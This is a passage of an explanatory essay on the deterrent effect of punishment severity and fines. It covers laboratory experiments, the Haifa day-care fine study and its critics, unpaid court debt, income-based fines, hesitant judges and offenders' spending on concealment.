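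Later evidence from the Italian pardon makes Doob and Webster's verdict seem too strong. There is also reason for some caution about the published studies, because Roodman obtained the data for eight of those he reviewed, found significant problems in seven, and reinterpreted four. More recent work has mainly looked at what happens after prison. In 2021 the criminologist Damon Petrich and colleagues combined 116 studies and found that custody either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with punishments outside prison.

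### Fixed chances in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can remove delay and ignorance, because participants know the chance of detection and the size of the fine, and pay the same day. Experimenters can also raise the chance of detection and lower the fine, or the reverse, so that the expected fine stays the same, which is hardly ever possible outside the laboratory.

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared heavier, rarer fines with lighter, more frequent ones in an experiment with 139 students in Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, the students could pay to comply with a regulation or break it and risk an inspection and a fine. The heavier, rarer fines usually produced more compliance when complying cost more than the expected fine, but the mixture mostly made no difference when complying cost less.

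Risk attitudes explain this well. Before the main task, the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83 per cent were risk-averse. Those who chose the safer lottery more often also complied more often. In Becker's theory, severity deters risk-averse people more than certainty does.

Friesen describes an earlier experiment on price-fixing by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, in which students responded more to the fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection. The prisoners' response is what Becker expected if criminals like risk. But both groups gave mostly risk-averse answers to Block and Gerety's hypothetical questions about risk, so it is unclear whether a taste for risk explains the difference.

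Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested Becker's explanation in an experiment that excluded stigma and concern for the present. As predicted, risk-averse participants responded more to severity than to certainty. Risk-seeking participants responded more to certainty only when punishment was severe and frequent enough that offending lost money on average. Becker's theory therefore describes risk-averse people better than the risk-seeking people he needed to explain the field evidence.

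Other participants don't fit Becker's model at all. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) gave 129 students in Germany 50 points each and let them take up to 90 from another person. Thefts were detected at random, and a detected thief got nothing and paid a fine. The table shows the students' choices in the first part of the experiment, before anyone had faced a different penalty.

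| Chance of detection | Fine | Average profit from taking all 90 | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 65.0 |
| 60% | 6 | 32.4 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 | 67.8 |
| 60% | 20 | 24 | 81.7 |
| 70% | 40 | −1 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 40 | −14 | 24.5 |

Moderate penalties increased theft, and only the heaviest penalty clearly reduced it. Without any penalty, about half the students left the other person a share. With a 60 per cent chance of a 20-point fine, more than 80 per cent took everything. Hörisch and Strassmair think the fine led students to think about risk instead of fairness. Some students kept taking more after the penalty was reduced or removed.

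The two lines with nearly equal profits, 32.4 and 32.5, test certainty against severity. The students took about the same amount in both, so certainty and severity seemed interchangeable. But each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The effect of certainty may depend on how certain punishment already is. In Jing and Riyanto's *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence* (2022), an offender could bribe a monitor to report him innocent, and the monitor lost her wage if her false report was exposed. When exposure was already likely, making it more likely reduced crime and bribery, and worked better than raising the wage she stood to lose. When exposure was unlikely, neither change helped, and a higher wage even seemed to encourage bribery. The offender's own penalty never changed, so the results are more relevant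 to punishing corrupt inspectors than to fining offenders.

The students' stronger response to severity in some of these experiments doesn't contradict the evidence on prison. A fine that a student pays an hour later is more like a parking fine than the tenth year of a prison sentence. Students are also an unusual sample, the sums were small, and no one in these games could inspect less after a penalty rose.

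### What a null result can tell us

Tsebelis supported his model in 1989 with the inconclusive evidence on deterrence that Nagin had reviewed in 1978. If heavier penalties have no effect on crime, as the inspection game predicts, studies should not find a consistent effect.

According to Lee and McCrary, Nagin criticized the early studies for ignoring the effect of crime on punishment. Such studies could report deterrence where there was none or miss it where it existed, so they cannot establish either that punishment deters crime or that it doesn't.

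Even with better data, accident figures alone cannot show why a harsher penalty had no obvious effect. Finland doubled the maximum sentence for drink-driving from two to four years in 1950, and Ross found no obvious drop in accidents. On Tsebelis's account, the police may have relaxed enforcement. But drivers may not have heard of the change, the third and fourth years may have seemed too remote to matter, or judges may have gone on imposing the old sentences. Doubling the penalty also adds little to the threat when drivers are very unlikely to be tested.

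The Florida result conflicts with Tsebelis's model, although it looks like the best modern support for it. Police patrols don't change when one teenager turns 18, so the chance of arrest stays the same while the punishment rises. Someone who was indifferent the day before should now stop offending. Similarly, in Rasmusen's football example, the jealous captains stop passing altogether, and only the average for all captains stays constant. Becker and Tsebelis both predict that these teenagers will respond, but the teenagers hardly did. The null result is therefore evidence against the calculating offender in both models, at least among young people already in trouble with the police.

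Crime falls when cities hire more police, whereas in the inspection game extra police do not reduce crime if the force already has time to spare. This suggests that most forces are short of time, in which case a heavier penalty reduces crime, as in the classical model. The guards in Buenos Aires and the extra officers in London are weaker evidence on this point because their orders kept them in place however few thieves they met.

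A study would have to observe inspections to support Tsebelis, because in his basic game doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves crime unchanged. The long American rise in punishment shows no sign of a fall in inspections. Lee and McCrary report that between 1970 and 2006 the share of the population behind bars grew by 373 per cent, while the number of people working in criminal justice, relative to the population, rose by 107 per cent. This is only rough evidence against Tsebelis, because the second figure includes prison guards and court staff, and voters alarmed by crime may have demanded both more punishment and more enforcement.

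Even a fall in inspections after fines rise would not be conclusive evidence for the inspection game, because a model in Becker's tradition can also predict one. In *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, Friehe and Miceli (2016) model offenders who spend money on avoiding detection and an authority that wants to limit both the harm from crime and the cost of enforcement. A heavier sanction gives offenders more reason to hide. If hiding makes police work less productive, the authority may cut back on enforcement, and crime can even rise.

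Tsebelis expects offending to return to its old level, whereas Friehe and Miceli expect offenders to put more effort into concealment and say crime could settle higher or lower than before. On the German motorways, camera sessions fell by about as much as Tsebelis would predict, but speeding was still lower in the first year, so only later records could show whether it rose back to its old level.

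## How offenders perceive, interpret and pay fines

A higher fine can fail to deter crime even when inspectors keep checking as often as before. Offenders may not hear about it, may take it as permission to offend, or may never pay it. Courts may also be reluctant to impose it, and offenders may spend more to avoid getting caught.

### Fines that people have not heard of

People respond to what they believe the inspection rate and the fine to be, even when they are wrong. Suppose the fine in the running example rises from 6 to 25 while the inspection rate stays at one half. If only 40 per cent of people hear about the increase, the other 60 per cent still expect to lose 3 and keep offending.

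People's beliefs about punishment can be far from the truth. In 2005 the criminologist Gary Kleck and colleagues compared what residents of 54 large American counties believed about arrests and sentences with official records, and found almost no relation. German drivers still quoted something close to the old speeding fines four years after the fines rose. In the 2026 online experiment, potential offenders expected nearly the same chance of detection whatever the sanction. Traxler and Dušek (2023) report in *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* that the authority in the Czech town of Říčany introduced two of its three speed cutoffs without telling the public, and that drivers did not learn the cutoffs over time.

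One reply is that most residents never consider robbing anyone and have no reason to know the risks. Offenders may know more because they learn from experience. The economist Lance Lochner examined surveys that followed young American men for several years. Those who committed crimes and escaped arrest lowered their estimate of the risk, while those who were arrested raised it. A sibling's experience had a similar effect, but the arrests of strangers had little.

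Suppose a driver has met an inspector on 2 of 10 trips and so estimates the inspection rate at 20 per cent. At a fine of 25, speeding just breaks even. If the next trip passes without an inspection, the estimate falls to 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, and the driver speeds. If the driver meets an inspector instead, the estimate rises to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent, and the driver does not speed until five more trips have passed without an inspection. At a fine of 50, it would take 20 such trips, because the estimate would have to fall below 10 per cent. A larger fine can therefore make each inspection deter for longer, provided the driver knows the amount.

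### The day-care centres

A fine can also change how people understand the rule itself. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (2000), for which Gneezy and Rustichini ran an experiment at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998.

The centres closed at four in the afternoon. If parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract specified no penalty. Research assistants first counted late pick-ups at ten centres for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The owner added the fine to the monthly bill, and the teacher who had waited got nothing extra. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the assistants kept counting for another four weeks.

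| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. With about 34 children at each centre, the share of pick-ups that were late rose from roughly one in 20 to one in nine.

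The 1998 draft of the article includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness hardly changed. The published version leaves out this centre and mentions two centres with incomplete records. With the seventh centre included, the average still rises from 7.8 late pick-ups a week before the fine to 16.8 after it was removed.

The draft, unlike the published article, also discusses Tsebelis. Gneezy and Rustichini summarise his game between the police and drivers and group it with the general point that a penalty changes other people's behaviour as well as the offender's. They write that no refinement of deterrence theory they knew of, including his, considers that a penalty might increase the behaviour it punishes. His mechanism could not have operated at the day-care centres, because a teacher had to stay until the last child left. Detection was therefore certain, and nobody could inspect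 less.

### Why lateness might have risen

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. The owner might have expelled the child, so they kept lateness low enough not to provoke her. A modest fine suggested that she was mild and that nothing worse would follow. Over the next few weeks, parents tested this by coming late more often. When the fine ended, they still believed that she was mild, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

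In the second explanation, each parent's lateness depends on everyone else's. The first late parent makes a teacher stay late, but the second adds almost nothing to her burden. A centre can therefore settle into a pattern where nearly all parents are on time or one where many are late, and the fine may have moved the centres from the first to the second.

The third explanation is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. With a fine, it became a service for sale, and they bought as much as they wanted. This explains why lateness increased, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, that something once sold remains a commodity. They concede that their data cannot rule out either the information or the norms account. The information account seems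 preferable to me only because it is simpler, as a single change in belief explains the whole pattern.

All three accounts are about introducing a fine where there was none. Drivers already know that speeding carries a fine, so raising it from 100 to 200 euros doesn't show them that the authority is lenient, or lead them to treat what was once a favor as something they can buy.

The fine was also small, at ten shekels (about $2.70), compared with 75 shekels for illegal parking and 1,000 for running a red light. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after half past four, so those who paid the fine got up to half an hour of child care at about the market rate. The result shows that a small new fine can increase the behavior it penalizes, but not that large fines fail to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to stop lateness.

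### Replications and criticism

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data and criticised the procedure in *Discussion of "Behavioral Economics"* (2006). He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers (quoted in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*). He also blamed economists who had publicised the result without examining it.

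Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' consent for him to call them. Again six centres introduced a 10-shekel fine and four did not. Lateness rose at the centres with a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The new data also covered individual families, and those who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most. The fine seems to have weakened restraint mainly among families who were already often late. The second study supports the first, but the same two economists ran both, so it isn't an independent replication.

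Online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre found the opposite. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and went back to their original answers when it ended. However, people may not be able to predict that a fine would make them less considerate.

A laboratory experiment suggests that the effect of a fine depends on the person. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some had to pay the partner a small fine for this, some a fine in proportion to the extra work, and some nothing. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines made people who generally cared about others perform worse and selfish people perform better.

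When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, people who cared about others complied more because they could no longer regard the payment as compensation. A traffic fine goes to the state, not to the pedestrians whom a speeding driver endangers, so it should be less likely to backfire than a fee that goes to the day-care centre.

### Fines that people do not pay

People may not pay a fine even if they know about it and accept its purpose. Traxler and Dušek examined 229,000 speeding tickets from the Říčany cameras, with fines of up to $90. Drivers paid about 76 per cent of the tickets in full within the 15-day deadline and 87 per cent within a year. A 10 per cent higher fine reduced on-time payment by only 1.2 percentage points, so revenue rose by almost 9 per cent.

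Drivers who miss the deadline can owe a late fee of up to $230. After a reform in 2018, the fine rose at three speed cutoffs, but at two of them the total that late payers owed stayed about the same, so the higher fine there made no difference to a driver who was never going to pay on time.

These drivers were relatively well off, and the fines were modest. American criminal courts charge much larger sums to much poorer people. Besides fines, defendants owe fees for things such as prosecution, drug tests and probation. *The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions* (Finlay, Gross and colleagues, 2023) cites a report in which Florida's court clerks expected to collect only 9 per cent of what courts imposed for felonies.

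*Criminalizing Poverty* (Pager and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of relieving people of this debt in a randomised trial in Oklahoma County. The researchers recruited 606 people convicted of misdemeanours (less serious crimes), all of whom had public defenders because they could not afford a lawyer. They relieved 295 of these people, chosen at random, of everything they owed the county's criminal courts, and gave the other 311 no relief. After a year, the two groups had similar rates of new charges, convictions and jail bookings. The people without relief had paid less than 5 per cent of their debt, although the courts had issued warrants, seized tax refunds and hired debt collectors.

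*The long-term impact of debt relief for indigent defendants* (Bing, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) followed the same people for 44 months. New charges and convictions still did not differ between those who received relief and those who did not. In the group without relief, 46 per cent had a new charge and 40 per cent had a new conviction. But 65 per cent of this group had gone to jail at some point, compared with 55 per cent of those with relief. This difference appeared only after about 20 months, because the court's payment plans delayed arrest warrants for two years. The people without relief had owed an average of $1,141 for the original case and had paid $137 of it.

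These defendants paid 12 per cent of their fines on average. If an offender expects to pay that share of a fine of 25 and the inspection rate is one half, the expected cost is 1.5 instead of 12.5, so an offence with a gain of 5 is worth committing. Raising the fine to 100 would deter this person only if payments rose with it, and someone who has just 3 units to spend will pay 3 whether the fine is 25 or 100. Jail for non-payment is a further punishment, but it may come two years later, and many offenders are too impatient for such a distant threat to deter them much.

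The trial is a limited test of deterrence because it measured the effect of owing money rather than the threat of a fine. About a fifth of the people given relief did not know about it, and those who did could expect to owe money again after a new offence. The trial was also too small to rule out sizeable effects at 12 months. According to Finlay and colleagues, the data were consistent with anything from a 36 per cent fall in convictions to a 35 per cent rise.

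Finlay and colleagues narrowed this range by studying nine increases in court fines and fees, from $17 to $6,000, in Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin between 2003 and 2014. Eight applied to anyone convicted from a certain date onwards, so a person convicted of a misdemeanour in Florida on 30 June 2004 owed $65 less than one convicted the next day. People on either side of the dates reoffended at almost the same rate over the following ten years. The data rule out a fall in convictions of more than 0.9 per cent and a rise of more than 4.8 per cent. Earnings did not change noticeably either. Their result for one increase, a $200 fee in Wisconsin, conflicts with an earlier study of its effect on reoffending by the economist Tyler Giles.

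This comparison also measures the effect of debt, because people convicted on 30 June and on 1 July faced the same penalty for their next offence. But Finlay and colleagues also found no fall in the targeted offences among the general population after the increases, which is evidence against deterrence by threat. They cannot tell whether people didn't know about the new charges, expected not to pay, or knew and did not care. In Finland, drivers with larger speeding fines did reoffend less for some months, but they had mostly committed no crime, whereas the American defendants already had the much heavier burden of a conviction.

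Ordinary traffic fines can also cause financial trouble. In *Fines and Financial Wellbeing*, Mello matched traffic tickets to credit reports and found that speeding fines averaging $195 were followed by $34 more in unpaid bills with debt collectors. In a 2021 draft, which used tickets from Florida, the effects were concentrated among drivers with below-median incomes. A Tax Policy Center report, *How Fines and Fees Impact Family Well Being* (2024), estimates that about one in six American adults under retirement age incurred fines or fees in 2023, mostly for traffic or parking. The minority with fines or fees from courts or jails owed more and had more trouble paying.

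### Fines scaled to income

Fines in proportion to income, such as Finland's day-fines for speeding, are one answer to non-payment. The table shows what two people without children would each owe for ten day-fines under the Finnish formula, compared with a flat fine that raises the same total.

| Monthly net income | Income-based fine | Share of a month's income | Flat fine | Share of a month's income |
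|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200 | €158 | 13% | €558 | 46% |
| €6,000 | €958 | 16% | €558 | 9% |

Under the income-based system, the person on €1,200 can probably pay, so a threat to collect the fine is believable. A legislature can also raise the number of day-fines for the offence without taking most of a month's income from anyone.

Income-based fines require the authority to know people's incomes, and the Finnish speeding data suggest that offenders find the amount harder to predict. These fines may also be lower for poor offenders who would have paid a flat fine, and so deter them less. Finlay and colleagues report that 35 American states require courts to consider ability to pay for some charges, but that most charges are exempt and courts often ignore the requirement.

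### Judges who hesitate

Becker suggested that courts may convict less readily when the punishment is heavy. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, modeled this idea and tested it with 192 participants at a university in Aachen, Germany. Half acted as potential thieves, who could steal money meant for charity, and half acted as judges. The money sometimes vanished by accident, so judges who saw it was gone did not know whether it had been stolen. Fining someone cost the judge nothing.

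Judges punished less often when the fine was large and when accidents were more likely. They minded fining an innocent person much more than letting a thief go. About a fifth of them never punished anyone. Thieves responded more to the risk of error than to the size of the fine.

The model explains how this can undo an increase. Suppose the theft is worth 5 and the evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance that the suspect is innocent. A judge who minds each unit of an undeserved fine w times as much as each unit of unpunished theft will convict if

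0.2 · w · F ≤ 0.8 · 5,

which means w has to be at most 20/F. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 4 among judges, a larger fine shrinks the share who convict in exact proportion.

| Fine | Convictions, 20% chance of innocence | Expected fine for a guilty suspect | Convictions, 2% chance of innocence | Expected fine for a guilty suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 100% | 6 |
| 25 | 20% | 5 | 100% | 25 |
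| 100 | 5% | 5 | 61% | 61 |

When the evidence is weak, the expected fine stays at 5 however high the legislature sets the fine, even though the police catch as many people as before. If most judges were near the top of the range, the expected fine would even fall as the fine rose. When the evidence is strong, a fine of 25 has its full effect. Reluctance to convict should therefore matter more when an offence is hard to prove than when a camera has photographed a car at 130 km/h.

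In the experiment, the judges' reluctance worked against deterrence but did not clearly cancel it. By contrast, the enforcers in the 2026 online experiment chose more detection when a person had set a heavy sanction. But they did not risk punishing an innocent person, because every theft they detected was real.

### Spending on not getting caught

To lower their risk of being fined, drivers can buy radar detectors, and companies can pay lawyers or hide their records. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that heavier fines give offenders a reason to spend more on such measures.

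The table uses an inspection rate of one half. In the middle columns, spending an amount s on concealment divides the chance of a fine by 1 + s, and the offender chooses the s that minimizes concealment spending plus the expected fine. In the last column, the offender can instead buy a device for 4 that prevents detection completely.

| Fine | Cost of offending without concealment | Spending on concealment | Total cost with concealment | Total cost with a perfect device for 4 |
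|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 18 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.1 | 13.1 | 4 |

Partial concealment makes a larger fine less effective, but the fine can still deter. To stop someone who gains 5, it has to be above 18 instead of 10. With the perfect device, offending never costs more than 4, so no fine, however large, can stop that person.

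Money spent on concealment is also wasted, since it neither compensates victims nor reaches the state. With partial concealment, a person who gains 20 from an offence commits it whether the fine is 25 or 100, but spends 2.5 on hiding at the lower fine and 6.1 at the higher. Friehe and Miceli note that economists see this as a main reason why governments rarely set the largest possible fine. Offenders' actual spending is hard to measure because the most successful concealment leaves no record.
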